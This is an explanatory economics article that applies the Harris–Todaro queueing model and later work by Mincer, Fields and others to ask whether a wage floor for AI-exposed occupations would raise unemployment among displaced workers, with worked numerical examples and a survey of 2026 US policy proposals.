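# Would a wage floor for AI-exposed occupations raise displaced workers' unemployment? The Harris–Todaro prediction examined

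## The question, the workers and the kinds of wage floor

A wage floor is the lowest pay an employer may legally offer for a given kind of work. The familiar kind is a minimum wage that applies to nearly every job, but a legislature can also set a floor for only one industry or occupation. In 1970 John Harris and Michael Todaro showed that a minimum wage covering only city jobs can create lasting unemployment, because people give up other work to wait for the better-paid jobs.

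That old result may also apply to jobs exposed to artificial intelligence. Suppose AI takes over much of the work in an occupation such as customer support, employers cut staff, and the law sets a minimum wage for the remaining staff. The workers who have just lost their jobs are the most likely to queue for the remaining ones. The question is whether the wage floor would leave more of them unemployed.

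### What would count as a yes

Unemployment among former support staff will probably rise after employers bring in AI, with or without a wage floor. Anyone who compares only the years before and after will therefore attribute to the floor a rise that the technology caused. The right comparison is between the same AI shock with a floor and without one. The floor raises displaced workers' unemployment if the people who held the jobs when the shock came spend more time unemployed with it than they would have without it.

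"Unemployed" has a narrower meaning here than "out of work". US statisticians count a jobless person as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, or expect a recall from a temporary layoff. Someone who gives up looking, or who retrains full time without looking for a job, is not counted as unemployed.

A floor could also reduce the number of covered jobs (those it applies to) and lower pay in outside work (jobs it doesn't apply to that a displaced worker could take). People often confuse these two effects with unemployment. An example with invented numbers, starting with 1,000 people in one occupation when AI arrives, shows how the three differ.

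| | AI, no floor | Floor cuts jobs, no extra queue | Floor keeps jobs, longer queue | Floor cuts jobs, longer queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in covered jobs | 800 | 760 | 800 | 760 |
| In outside work | 150 | 190 | 120 | 160 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

If the floor eliminates 40 jobs but does not lengthen the queue for vacancies, all 40 workers find outside work and unemployment does not change. Those workers earn less, and their arrival may also lower pay for people already doing that work. If the floor eliminates no jobs but its higher pay leads 30 more people to hold out for a vacancy, unemployment rises by 30. A study of whether a wage floor caused job losses therefore does not show, on its own, whether the floor raised unemployment.

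The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose the floor raised the number of displaced workers from 200 to 240 and the number of them unemployed from 50 to 56. Their unemployment rate would fall from 25 to 23 per cent, although six more people were out of work. Following the original 1,000 workers is safer.

### Exposure and displacement

An AI-exposed occupation is one in which AI can do or speed up a large share of the tasks. To measure exposure, researchers usually take each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Labor Department database, have raters judge what AI could do with each one, and add up the results. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) counts a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. It separates tasks the model could speed up by itself from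 tasks that would need further software built around the model.

An exposure score of this sort describes which tasks the technology could affect, but not how employers will respond. A firm whose staff can work twice as fast may serve twice as many customers, or it may dismiss half the staff. A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job through no fault of their own, because the employer needs less of that work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar definition in its surveys, counting people who lost jobs because their plant or company closed or moved, their employer had too little work for them, or their position or shift was abolished. These categories do not record whether AI was the reason.

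Exposure scores are imprecise, which makes them awkward to use in a law. The law would need a cut-off, and two occupations with nearly identical scores could fall on opposite sides of it. The list of covered occupations would also need regular revision, because a task that raters marked as safe in 2023 may not be safe now. Each revision would change which jobs count as outside the wage floor.

### Why an ordinary minimum wage would mostly miss

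Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed to language models, as one would expect of a technology that writes, summarises and programs. A minimum wage "binds" only where employers would otherwise pay less than it requires. The US federal minimum, $7.25 an hour since 2009, is therefore irrelevant to software developers, whose median pay in 2024 was above $60 an hour according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is nearly as irrelevant to customer service representatives, whose median pay was around $20.

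Even a very large increase in the minimum wage would reach only part of the exposed workforce. The most ambitious current proposal is $25 an hour. Its sponsor, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, says about 45 per cent of American workers earn less than that (NHPR, *Murphy proposes largest federal minimum wage increase in U.S. history*, 2026). A $25 minimum would raise pay for many workers in call centres and data entry but for very few in programming, law or finance. To raise pay in those fields, the floor would have to vary by occupation or industry.

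A wage floor can matter later even if it raises no one's pay when it takes effect. Suppose an occupation pays $40 an hour and the law sets its floor at $38. Nothing happens at first. Then AI reduces demand for the work, and pay would fall to $32 without the floor. The floor now binds, and employers lay off some workers they would have kept at $32. For well-paid exposed occupations, this seems likelier than the usual minimum-wage case, in which the legislature raises the floor above the going wage in a stable market.

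### How a law could set the floor

The simplest legal form is a general minimum wage, such as the one proposed in the U.S. Senate's *Living Wage For All Act* (2026), S. 4981. Senator Murphy introduced the bill on 14 July 2026 with Senators Blumenthal, Wyden and Kim, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. Employers with at least 500 employees or $1 billion in annual revenue would start at $12 an hour and reach $25 after five years. Other employers would also start at $12 but would have twelve years to reach $25. After that, the minimum would become two-thirds of the national median hourly wage whenever that exceeded the minimum already in force.

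Two-thirds of the median wage exceeds $25 only once the median passes $37.50. If Murphy's 45 per cent figure is right, the median today is not far above $25, so the link to the median could have no effect for years. The "general" minimum would also have two tiers for a while. Five years in, a large employer would have to pay $25 and a small one $20.60, and this 21 per cent gap for the same work might tempt people to hold out for the better-paying employer. The bill does not mention AI or set rates by occupation.

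Prevailing-wage rules do set rates by occupation. Under the Davis–Bacon Act of 1931, contractors on federally funded construction must pay at least the going local rate for each trade, which the Labor Department works out from surveys. This floor covers an electrician working on a federal courthouse but not one doing the same work on a private office block. The Service Contract Act of 1965 applies a similar method to services that the federal government buys. It is a closer model for clerical and call-centre jobs, but it leaves out professional and managerial staff, who account for much of the exposure to AI. Prevailing wages follow market wages with a delay, so if AI lowered pay, contractors would have to keep paying the earlier, higher rate for a time.

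The remaining way to set a wage floor is across a whole industry, through sectoral bargaining or an industry standards board. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* defines sectoral bargaining as negotiation between one or more unions and many employers, leading to an agreement that binds every workplace in an industry, sector or region. American labour law has not traditionally provided for this. With an industry standards board, a government appoints a panel, commonly with seats for workers, employers and the public, to develop standards for the industry.

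Such boards exist already, but many can only advise, and advice on pay becomes a wage floor only when some authority makes it binding. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025), a research centre at Harvard Law School, describes Nevada's board for home care and Seattle's for domestic workers, both of which issue recommendations. In Detroit, the city council can set up a board for an industry, and 150 workers in that industry can petition for one. In the centre's view, federal labour law does not override state and local boards if legislators structure them correctly.

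Binding boards could raise pay further up the scale than a minimum wage does. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, an economic research institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimates that sectoral standards would raise wages by around 13 per cent at the bottom and 8 per cent in the middle. In the thirty states with minimum wages above the federal one, the largest gains would come around the middle. These estimates cover pay, and the harder question here is how employers and job-seekers would respond. PERI suggests health and education for pilot schemes, partly because the work must be done where the patients and pupils are and employers cannot send it abroad. AI-exposed occupations are close to the opposite, because work done on a screen is the easiest to hand to software or send to another country. Good results from a board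 for nurses would therefore be weak evidence about a board for programmers.

Several left-leaning think tanks support using these institutions for AI. Patrick Oakford's Roosevelt Institute brief of 12 November 2026, *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, proposes sectoral bargaining and industry standard boards. Oakford wants Congress to lift the federal preemption that stands in the way of bargaining with several employers at once over AI and related technologies. Preemption here means that the National Labor Relations Act shuts out state law on the same subject. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* lists sectoral bargaining and tripartite boards among the ways to give workers a say in how firms use AI. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership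 has sometimes not been enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that sectoral bargaining can help.

A board with a say over AI wouldn't necessarily set a wage floor, though. It could just require notice before layoffs or limit how managers use monitoring software. Only a board with binding power over pay would create the incentive to queue that Harris and Todaro described.

Whichever form a legislature chose, it would have to decide where coverage stops. An occupational floor applies whether the worker is employed by a bank, an airline or a hospital, but an employer may avoid it by changing the job title. An industry floor is harder to avoid by renaming jobs but easier to avoid by contracting the work out. It also covers people whom AI hardly affects. A floor for banking, for example, would cover a bank's security guards as well as its support staff. Narrower coverage leaves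 more uncovered jobs for displaced workers to take, but it also widens the pay gap between covered and uncovered jobs, which could persuade them not to take the uncovered ones.

### What the 2026 AI bills do instead

Members of Congress proposed a series of bills on AI and jobs in 2026, many of them for training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The prominent Democratic proposals mostly aim to support workers' incomes or improve their prospects after they lose their jobs.

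Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, released as a draft on 23 October, is chiefly about unemployment insurance. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would set minimum standards for benefits, pay them for longer in downturns, and add a jobseeker's allowance for people the system now misses, such as gig workers. According to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), benefits could run for 52 weeks, rather than the usual limit of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. A separate programme called Transition Wages would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake says this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years.

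Despite its name, Transition Wages would not set a wage floor. If one existed alongside it, the bill would still affect the queue for covered jobs. Longer benefits reduce the income people lose while waiting, but payments that depend on retraining give them a reason to stop waiting.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act focuses more on training. Its main element is an AI Horizon Fund. His office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* had earlier described this as a federal fund that leading AI companies would pay into. Supporters quoted in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the bill would fund job training and paid work that leads to a credential, expand national service jobs and strengthen unemployment benefits.

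Of the proposals that are not wage floors in law, Representative Ayanna Pressley's federal job guarantee comes closest to being one. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports that she reintroduced a resolution for locally administered jobs paying at least $25 an hour. If these jobs were open to everyone, a private employer offering $18 would struggle to hire, so $25 would become a floor in practice. But in principle, nobody would have to queue for a guaranteed job. The guarantee would also raise the pay a displaced worker could count on outside the old occupation, whereas a floor for exposed occupations raises the pay inside it. A former call-centre worker might be better off at $25 than in the lost job, but a former software developer would earn less than half the old wage and might prefer to wait.

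## The Harris–Todaro model: how an urban minimum wage creates a queue

In the 1960s, people across tropical Africa were leaving farms for cities where many residents already had no work. Migration was accelerating even though an additional farm worker still increased the harvest. Standard economic models assumed that wages would adjust until everyone had a job, so they could not explain why people kept moving to cities with lasting unemployment. Some writers instead attributed the migration to the appeal of the city's "bright lights". *Migration, Unemployment and Development* (Harris and Todaro, 1970) showed that the migrants could be making a sensible choice.

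Gary Fields's encyclopedia entry *Harris-Todaro Model* describes Kenya's Tripartite Agreements, in which employers agreed to hire more workers and unions agreed in return to hold wages steady. The agreements should have reduced unemployment in Nairobi and the other large cities. Instead it appeared to rise, "as far as anyone could tell", which suggests the figures were unreliable. Mureithi, in *Effectively increasing employment*, judges that the agreements of 1964 and 1970 raised employment in the short run but had no lasting effect, because they gave employers no economic incentive. If so, unemployment could have climbed back without new migration. Harris and Todaro's model offers a different explanation, that the new jobs attracted more job-seekers than they employed.

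### How the model works

The model has two sectors, farming and city manufacturing. Anyone who wants farm work can get it at the going wage. Manufacturers must pay at least a legal minimum, which is set well above farm pay, and they hire only as long as one more worker adds at least that minimum to the value of their output. The minimum therefore determines how many city jobs there are.

A person has to be in the city to get one of those jobs. When job seekers outnumber jobs, employers choose among them at random, and choose again each period. Everyone in the city labour force then has the same chance of being employed, equal to the number of jobs divided by the size of that labour force. The expected wage is the city wage multiplied by that chance. People move to the city while the expected wage is above the farm wage, and stop when the two are equal.

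Harris and Todaro write this as eight equations with eight unknowns. In simpler letters than theirs, with *m* for the minimum wage and *N* for the total number of workers:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* = a(*F*) | Farm output depends on the number of farm workers, with land and equipment fixed |
| *M* = g(*J*) | Manufacturing output depends on the number of city jobs, with capital fixed |
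| *P* = p(*M*/*A*) | Food costs more, in terms of manufactured goods, when it is relatively scarce |
| *w* = *P* × a′(*F*) | The farm wage equals the value of what one more farm worker produces |
| *m* = g′(*J*) | Manufacturers hire until one more worker produces just the minimum wage |
| *e* = *m* × *J*/*S* | The expected city wage is the minimum wage times the share of the city labour force, *S*, in work |
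| *F* + *S* = *N* | Everyone is either on a farm or in the city labour force |
| *w* = *e* | Migration stops when the farm wage equals the expected city wage |

The equilibrium condition is thus *w* = *m* × *J*/*S*. If the minimum wage is above the farm wage, the city labour force has to be larger than the number of jobs, and the difference is unemployment:

Unemployment = *S* − *J* = (*m*/*w* − 1) × *J*

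The formula is easiest to use when the farm wage stays constant however many people leave, a simplification that Fields (2005) adopts in *A Welfare Economic Analysis of Labor Market Policies in the Harris-Todaro Model*.

### A worked example

Suppose farming pays 1, the city's minimum wage is 2, and manufacturers want 100 workers at that wage. If 100 people are in the city, all of them have jobs and the expected wage is 2, so more people come. With 150 in the city, the chance of a job is two in three and the expected wage is 1.33, which is still more than farming pays. At 200, the chance is one in two, the expected wage is 1, and nobody on a farm would gain by moving. The city now has 100 people in work and 100 unemployed. If another 50 arrived, the expected wage would drop to 0.80 and some people would go back.

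Each migrant has made a reasonable choice, giving up a certain wage of 1 for an even chance of 2 or nothing. Harris and Todaro quote Gugler, a sociologist of African labour migration, who called this migration a "game of lottery" that people enter knowing the odds are poor. If migrants were more cautious and required an expected wage of 1.25 before giving up a certain 1, the queue would be shorter but would still exist, with only 160 people in the city and 60 of them unemployed.

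If the city then gains ten jobs at the same pay, people move there until its labour force reaches 220, of whom 110 have jobs and 110 do not. The ten new jobs have drawn in 20 people and raised the number of unemployed by ten, a result economists call the Todaro paradox.

The effect is this large because farm pay stays constant in the example. In the original model, farm pay rises as people leave, because each remaining worker has more land and food becomes more expensive. The higher pay discourages further migration. In Harris and Todaro's milder illustration, a city with 25 per cent unemployment gains 100 jobs and 125 people move in. The number of unemployed rises by 25, but the unemployment rate falls because this is only 20 per cent of the newcomers. Harris and Todaro expected more than one migrant per new job in many African economies, but they inferred this from plausible values in their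 equations and had not measured it.

Whether the Todaro paradox holds depends on how the city labour market is modelled. In *The Todaro Paradox Revisited*, Zenou examined a cut in urban unemployment benefit, another policy meant to reduce unemployment. The paradox disappears in an efficiency-wage model, where employers choose to pay above the market rate to get better work from their staff. It can survive in a search model, where workers and employers take time to find each other, and the cut can raise both employment and unemployment.

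In the model, if a new technology eliminated 50 of the 100 city jobs and the minimum wage stayed at 2, the city labour force would shrink from 200 to 100 and unemployment would fall from 100 to 50. This equilibrium applies only once everyone has had time to adjust, so unemployment probably would not fall in the first months after a wave of layoffs. Without the floor, pay in the two sectors would be equal and nobody in the model would be unemployed. The floor therefore accounts for all 50 of the remaining unemployed, even though unemployment is lower than before the technology arrived.

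### Pay gaps and expected pay

The floor opens a lasting gap between what a city job pays and what a farm job pays, 2 against 1 in the example. People move to the city while expected pay is higher there, and their arrival lowers each seeker's chance of a job until expected pay is the same in both places. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to say that people go on queuing after that point because expected pay is higher in the city.

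Average earnings across the whole workforce therefore equal the farm wage, a result Fields uses in his analysis. In the example, the 200 people in the city earn 200 in total, the same as they would have earned by farming, because the 100 with jobs gain as much as the 100 without jobs lose.

A floor does not necessarily enlarge the city's labour force either. An online teaching notebook, *The Harris-Todaro Model*, models an economy of 400 workers in which farm pay can adjust. Without a floor, both sectors pay 0.50 and employ 200 people each. A floor of 0.90 cuts manufacturing jobs to 62 and leaves about 68 people queuing for one. The other 270 or so work on farms, where the extra workers have lowered everyone's pay to 0.43. The city labour force has fallen from 200 to about 130, so the floor has both created unemployment and reduced migration.

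### Why a higher floor may not mean a longer queue

Harris and Todaro pointed out in two footnotes that whether a higher floor adds to unemployment depends on demand elasticity, the percentage fall in employment when the wage rises by one per cent. A higher floor makes each city job more attractive, but it also reduces the number of city jobs.

In the example, a 10 per cent rise takes the minimum wage from 2 to 2.20. If manufacturers cut five jobs, the remaining 95 support a city labour force of 209, and unemployment rises from 100 to 114. If they cut 30 jobs, the remaining 70 support a labour force of only 154, and unemployment falls to 84. In this second case, more people farm and fewer queue for city jobs, because the queue is worth joining for fewer people.

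Introducing a floor still creates unemployment in a model that had none. But if labour demand was elastic enough, Harris and Todaro could no longer assert that a higher floor creates more of it. They thought this case unlikely. With an elasticity below one, a higher floor reduces employment in both sectors, so unemployment must rise. Unemployment can also rise with an elasticity above one if food prices respond strongly to relative output. In their example, where labour demand has an elasticity of 1.5 and wages make up half of manufacturing output, unemployment rises with the floor as long as a one per cent change in relative output moves food prices by more than 0.67 per cent. Jacob Mincer and Fields later derived the conditions under which the queue shrinks.

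The evidence for "unlikely" was thin. Harris and Todaro's *Wage Policy and Employment in a Developing Economy* compared yearly changes in wages and in output per worker in Kenya's private sector between 1955 and 1966. Among African workers, who held most of the unskilled jobs, a 10 per cent wage rise went with employment about 7.6 per cent lower than output growth would otherwise have produced, an elasticity of 0.76.

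That estimate rests on about ten annual changes and is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Harris and Todaro also thought it was too low, partly because it leaves out the investment and output that higher wages discourage. They compared it with Lloyd Reynolds's estimates of 0.94 and 1.14 for Puerto Rico in the 1950s. All these figures are close to the level at which a higher wage floor no longer necessarily raises unemployment. They also describe unskilled industrial workers, so they are a poor guide to how many support staff an employer would replace with software if the law raised those workers' pay.

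### Subsidies, migration limits and a reply

Economists' usual remedy for a wage that is stuck too high is a subsidy that lowers the cost to employers while workers still receive the full wage. In the original example, a subsidy of 1 per city job would let manufacturers hire as if labour cost 1. If they then wanted 150 workers, the jobs would still pay 2, so the city labour force would grow to 300 and unemployment to 150. Harris and Todaro nevertheless favoured a limited subsidy, which they argued should stop where the output of one more city job just covers the farm output lost through the migration it causes.

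A government could instead limit migration. If it let only 100 people into the city, all of them would have work and everyone else would farm. This would remove the unemployment, but manufacturers would still employ 50 fewer people than if labour cost them 1.

The paper concluded that a government unable to lower the minimum wage needs both a subsidy and a limit on migration. The wage determines how many people employers hire and how many come looking for work. A subsidy increases hiring but leaves the pay gap that attracts migrants, while a limit on migration stops the excess arrivals but does not increase hiring. In the example, a subsidy of 1 and a limit of 150 people in the city produce full employment, and no worker would produce more by changing sector.

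Harris and Todaro had "grave reservations" about the ethics of restricting people's choices through migration limits. They also expected the limits to leave rural families worse off without compensation, since the families would lose city earnings and get lower prices for their crops. They still included the limits in the package they called optimal, so Fields overstates their objection in writing that they rejected migration limits on ethical grounds.

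Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1974), in *On Reanalyzing the Harris-Todaro Model*, replied that the government could reach the same result without restricting anyone's movement by paying the subsidy on every job, including farm jobs. In the example, manufacturers would again hire as if labour cost 1. Farm workers would also receive 2, so nobody would have a reason to queue. But the government would have to subsidise the entire workforce and raise the tax revenue to pay for it. To set the right rate, it would also need to know what a worker would produce once everyone was in the right place, which it can't observe beforehand.

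Raising farm pay shortens the queue even if the government leaves the wage floor unchanged. If farming paid 1.25 instead of 1, the city labour force in the example would fall from 200 to 160 and unemployment from 100 to 60. Kenya followed this advice by launching a rural development programme, and according to Fields's encyclopedia entry unemployment then fell, though a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the programme caused the fall.

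For displaced workers, the counterpart of higher farm pay is higher pay in outside work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, argues that firms automate too much when displaced workers recover only part of their lost income, as they generally have in the past. It therefore recommends retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the earnings of people who have to take a worse-paid job. In the Harris–Todaro model, wage insurance would also make the queue less attractive.

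### From city jobs to AI-exposed jobs

When the model is applied to a wage floor for AI-exposed occupations, covered jobs correspond to city jobs and outside work corresponds to farming. Unlike Harris and Todaro's migrants, who give up work to join the queue, displaced workers have already lost their jobs and join it simply by turning down outside work.

Taken literally, the formula gives implausibly high unemployment rates. The share of seekers out of work is 1 − *w*/*m*, so the two wage rates in Senator Murphy's bill, $25 and $20.60, imply unemployment of about 18 per cent among people trying for the large employers' jobs. In reality, most of them would take a job at a small firm and keep applying. The model rules this out because in it a farm worker has to move to the city before applying for a job there. If people in outside work had as good a chance of a covered job as the unemployed,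 nobody would gain by staying unemployed, and there would be no queue, however high the floor.

Unemployment benefits lengthen the queue. The unemployed earn nothing in the basic model. If they received 0.50 in the worked example, the city labour force would grow from 200 to 300 and the number without a city job from 100 to 200. In the notebook *The Harris-Todaro Model*, the number without a manufacturing job similarly rises from 68 to 197 when these people can earn 0.50 in casual work. Many of those 197 would be poorly paid rather than unemployed. This is more realistic for the cities the model describes, since Todaro (1997), in *Urbanization, unemployment and migration in Africa*, estimates that around half of the urban labour force in developing countries is informal.

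Harris and Todaro thought that how workers were selected would not alter their qualitative conclusions. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, offers some support. In a simulated labour market where AI systems and people compete for vacancies, screening changed who got the jobs but not how many people AI displaced. But a queue also depends on what people believe about their own chances, and a worker who expects to rank near the bottom has little reason to wait. A more serious problem is that the model's lottery covers every job in every period. Real employers keep most of their existing staff, so displaced workers compete only for vacancies and their chances are worse than the formula implies.

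The assumption of fixed capital is also doubtful, and was doubtful even in the 1960s. Harris and Todaro themselves concluded that rising wages had led Kenyan firms to replace some unskilled labour with capital, management and training. AI gives employers another substitute for workers, but it can also make their workers more valuable. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which only the formal sector uses AI. If AI replaces formal workers, a fall in its price reduces demand for them and more people work informally, but if AI complements them, formal employment grows. Workers in this model move between the sectors until pay is equal, so it has no queue and cannot show the added effect of a wage floor.

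Montes-Rojas and colleagues also cite a study of 14 Latin American countries in which educated and formal workers were more exposed to AI than others. These workers are less interchangeable than the unskilled migrants Harris and Todaro had in mind. The table lists the model's main assumptions, including that workers are interchangeable, and the likely effect on the queue when each one fails.

| Assumption in the model | Counterpart in an AI-exposed occupation | Likely effect on the queue |
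|---|---|---|
| Identical workers | Skills differ, and some carry over poorly to outside work | Longer for specialists, shorter for people with weak prospects of a covered job |
| Random hiring for every job | Existing staff stay, and displaced workers compete for vacancies | Shorter if vacancies are rare, longer among people who expect their old employer to rehire them |
| Free movement | Retraining and relocating cost time and money | Longer, as people put off leaving the occupation |
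| No search while employed | People can apply for covered jobs from outside work | Shorter |
| No benefits | Many have unemployment insurance, severance pay or savings | Longer while the money lasts |
| Competitive employers | Some employers can pay less than a worker's output is worth, so a moderate floor may cost no jobs | Longer, because the jobs remain and pay more |
| Fixed capital | Employers can buy more software when labour costs more | Shorter in the long run, but with more displaced workers at first |

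## When a higher floor lengthens the queue and when it shortens it

In the Harris–Todaro lottery, every city job is open in every period, but real job-seekers have to wait for a vacancy. *Unemployment Effects of Minimum Wages* (Mincer, 1974) allows for this in a two-sector model of the American minimum wage. In that model, the length of the queue depends on both the pay gap and the turnover rate, which is the share of covered jobs that fall vacant in a period.

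### Turnover and the pay gap

Suppose there are 100 covered jobs and ten of them fall vacant each period. The floor is 1.25 and outside work pays 1. People join the queue until their chance of a vacancy, multiplied by the floor, equals what they could earn outside. That chance is 0.8, so the ten vacancies attract 12.5 people and leave 2.5 of them unemployed. In general:

Queue ÷ covered jobs = turnover rate × (floor ÷ outside wage − 1)

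If every job fell vacant every period, the turnover rate would be 1 and the queue would be 25, as in Harris and Todaro's formula. There would be no queue if nobody ever left a covered job, because there would be no vacancies to wait for.

Economists who wrote about minimum wages usually assumed that workers who lost covered jobs moved to uncovered ones, while development economists assumed that high pay drew people into the covered sector. Mincer showed that either could be right. A floor 10 per cent above the old wage eliminates a share of covered jobs equal to 10 per cent times the demand elasticity, and creates a queue of roughly 10 per cent times the turnover rate. If the elasticity is higher than the turnover rate, more people lose jobs than queue for them, and the rest move to uncovered jobs and lower the pay there. If it is lower, the queue is larger than the job loss because people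 leave uncovered jobs to join it, and pay in those jobs rises, though never as far as the floor.

Changes in outside pay also affect the queue. If the covered sector has a fifth of the workforce, demand elasticity is 0.5 in both sectors and the turnover rate is 0.3, Mincer's equations imply that a 10 per cent floor eliminates 5 of every 100 covered jobs. For every 100 covered jobs, about 3.3 people queue and 1.7 move to outside work, where pay drops by 0.9 per cent. If the floor covered half the workforce instead, outside pay would drop by 2.5 per cent and the queue would grow to about 3.8. A legislature that kept adding occupations to its list of AI-exposed jobs could therefore lengthen the queue for every occupation on the list, including the original ones.

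Some people would stop working if outside pay fell. Their leaving keeps outside pay higher, which shortens the queue. Mincer thought that where welfare payments came close to the old wage, higher floors would mainly push people out of the labour force. Most of that effect would not appear in official unemployment figures.

### Waiting for a job that lasts

The formula above treats a covered job as lasting a single period. Gramlich (1976), in *Impact of Minimum Wages on Other Wages, Employment, and Family Incomes*, objected that people who get a covered job can usually keep it, which makes waiting more attractive. Gramlich preferred Harris and Todaro's measure, the chance that a worker has a covered job on a randomly chosen date.

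Mincer's paper also has a version with many periods, which meets most of this objection. Workers add up their expected pay over the future and discount later pay at a rate *i* per period. With *d* for the turnover rate, the result is:

Queue ÷ covered jobs = (1 + *i*) × *d* ÷ (*i* + *d*) × pay gap

Suppose a period is a month, 3 per cent of covered jobs fall vacant each month, the discount rate is 0.5 per cent a month and the pay gap is 25 per cent. The single-period formula gives a queue of less than one person per 100 covered jobs, while the many-period formula gives 21.5 people per 100. The many-period queue is longer because a covered job lasts almost three years on average, which makes it worth several months of waiting. The queue would be 25, as in Harris and Todaro's model, if workers did not discount future pay, and close to zero if they were very impatient. Low turnover therefore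 does little to shorten the queue if workers are patient and the jobs are secure.

Patience also narrows a disagreement about whether low-wage workers gain from a floor. In these models, they gain as a group if outside pay rises. In Gramlich's basic result, this happens when demand elasticity is below 1, and his adjustments for unemployment benefits and risk aversion give thresholds both above and below 1. Mincer argued that the elasticity must be below the turnover rate, a much stricter test. In the many-period version, the multiplier on the pay gap replaces the turnover rate. That multiplier is 0.86 in the monthly example, which brings Mincer's threshold close to Gramlich's basic threshold of 1.

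If covered employment is growing at rate *g*, employers have new posts to fill as well as old ones, and the multiplier becomes (1 + *i*) × (*d* + *g*) ÷ (*i* + *d*). Growth of 1 per cent a month would lengthen the queue in the example from about 22 to 29. Mincer used this to explain why the two groups of economists had observed different effects. Fast-growing, protected, high-wage sectors in developing countries attract long queues, whereas in the United States and other rich countries the main effects of a minimum wage are job loss and withdrawal from the labour force.

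Mincer used quarterly American data from 1954 to 1969 for ten groups defined by age, sex and race. In most groups, a higher minimum wage went with lower employment and a smaller labour force. Among men aged 20 to 24, the percentage fall in the labour force was about 64 per cent of the percentage fall in employment, which suggests that most of those who lost work stopped looking for it. Mincer concluded that demand for labour was too elastic for a higher floor to draw people in. However, fifteen years of national data can't cleanly separate the effect of the minimum wage from the effects of other changes, and teenagers and young men in low-paid jobs are a poor guide to what a laid-off accountant would do.

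### How a higher floor can lower unemployment

Fields (1994), in *The Unemployment Effects of Minimum Wages*, went back to the simple lottery and derived five propositions about a floor that covers part of the labour market:

1. The floor creates unemployment.
2. It pushes workers out of the covered sector if demand for their labour is elastic enough, and draws workers in if demand is inelastic enough.
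3. A higher demand elasticity can mean either more unemployment or less.
4. An outside wage that responds more strongly to the number of people in outside work can also mean either more or less.
5. A higher floor can mean either more or less.

The fifth proposition contradicts the usual textbook diagram, in which unemployment always rises with the minimum wage. That diagram assumes the minimum covers every job, so unemployed people have no uncovered work to take.

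Suppose the outside wage is fixed at 1, employers would offer 100 covered jobs at that wage, and the law sets a floor of 1.25. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, about 89 jobs remain. They attract 112 people, of whom 22 are unemployed. With an elasticity of 2, 64 jobs remain and attract 80 people, of whom 16 are unemployed. The floor eliminates more than three times as many jobs in the second case but leaves fewer people unemployed.

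Let *W* be the wage floor and *J* the number of covered jobs. The total number of people who hold or seek covered jobs is *W* × *J*. When the floor rises by 1 per cent, *J* falls by a percentage equal to the elasticity, so this total increases only if the elasticity is below 1.

Unemployment is (*W* − 1) × *J*. A 1 per cent rise in the floor raises the pay gap, *W* − 1, by *W*/(*W* − 1) per cent, which is 5 per cent when the floor is 1.25. It also cuts jobs, *J*, by a percentage equal to the elasticity. A higher floor therefore raises unemployment when the elasticity is below *W*/(*W* − 1) and lowers it when the elasticity is above. The table applies this to a range of floors, again starting from 100 jobs at a wage of 1.

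| Floor | Elasticity above which a higher floor lowers unemployment | Unemployed, elasticity 0.5 | Unemployed, elasticity 2 | Unemployed, elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 22 | 16 | 8 |
| 1.50 | 3 | 41 | 22 | 7 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 71 | 25 | 3 |
| 3.00 | 1.5 | 115 | 22 | 1 |

For a modest floor, the threshold is too high for Fields's possibility to matter much in practice. PERI estimates that sectoral standards would raise pay by up to 13 per cent, which corresponds to a floor of 1.13 and a threshold of almost 9. Harris and Todaro's estimates for unskilled labour were close to 1.

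But *W* is the ratio of the floor to what the worker could earn outside the occupation, and that ratio may be much larger than the raise the floor provides. If a displaced analyst could earn only $20 an hour elsewhere and the floor in the old occupation is $38, *W* is 1.9 and the threshold is about 2.1. Raising the floor could plausibly shorten the queue for well-paid workers with poor alternatives, but only because it eliminates so many of the jobs they are waiting for.

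If the wage floor doesn't itself alter turnover, slower turnover reduces the queue by the same proportion at every floor, so it would not change the unemployment threshold.

The numbers in the table all depend on a fixed outside wage. Fields defends this assumption for an economy with plenty of spare farmland, or for a covered sector that is very small compared with the rest. His alternative holds total outside earnings fixed, so pay per person falls as more people arrive. The next table compares the two assumptions for 200 workers, half of them in covered jobs before the law sets a floor of 1.25.

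| Demand elasticity | Covered jobs left | Unemployed if outside wage stays at 1 | Unemployed if outside wage adjusts | Outside wage after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 22 | 16 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 25 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 33 | 8 | 25 | 0.70 |

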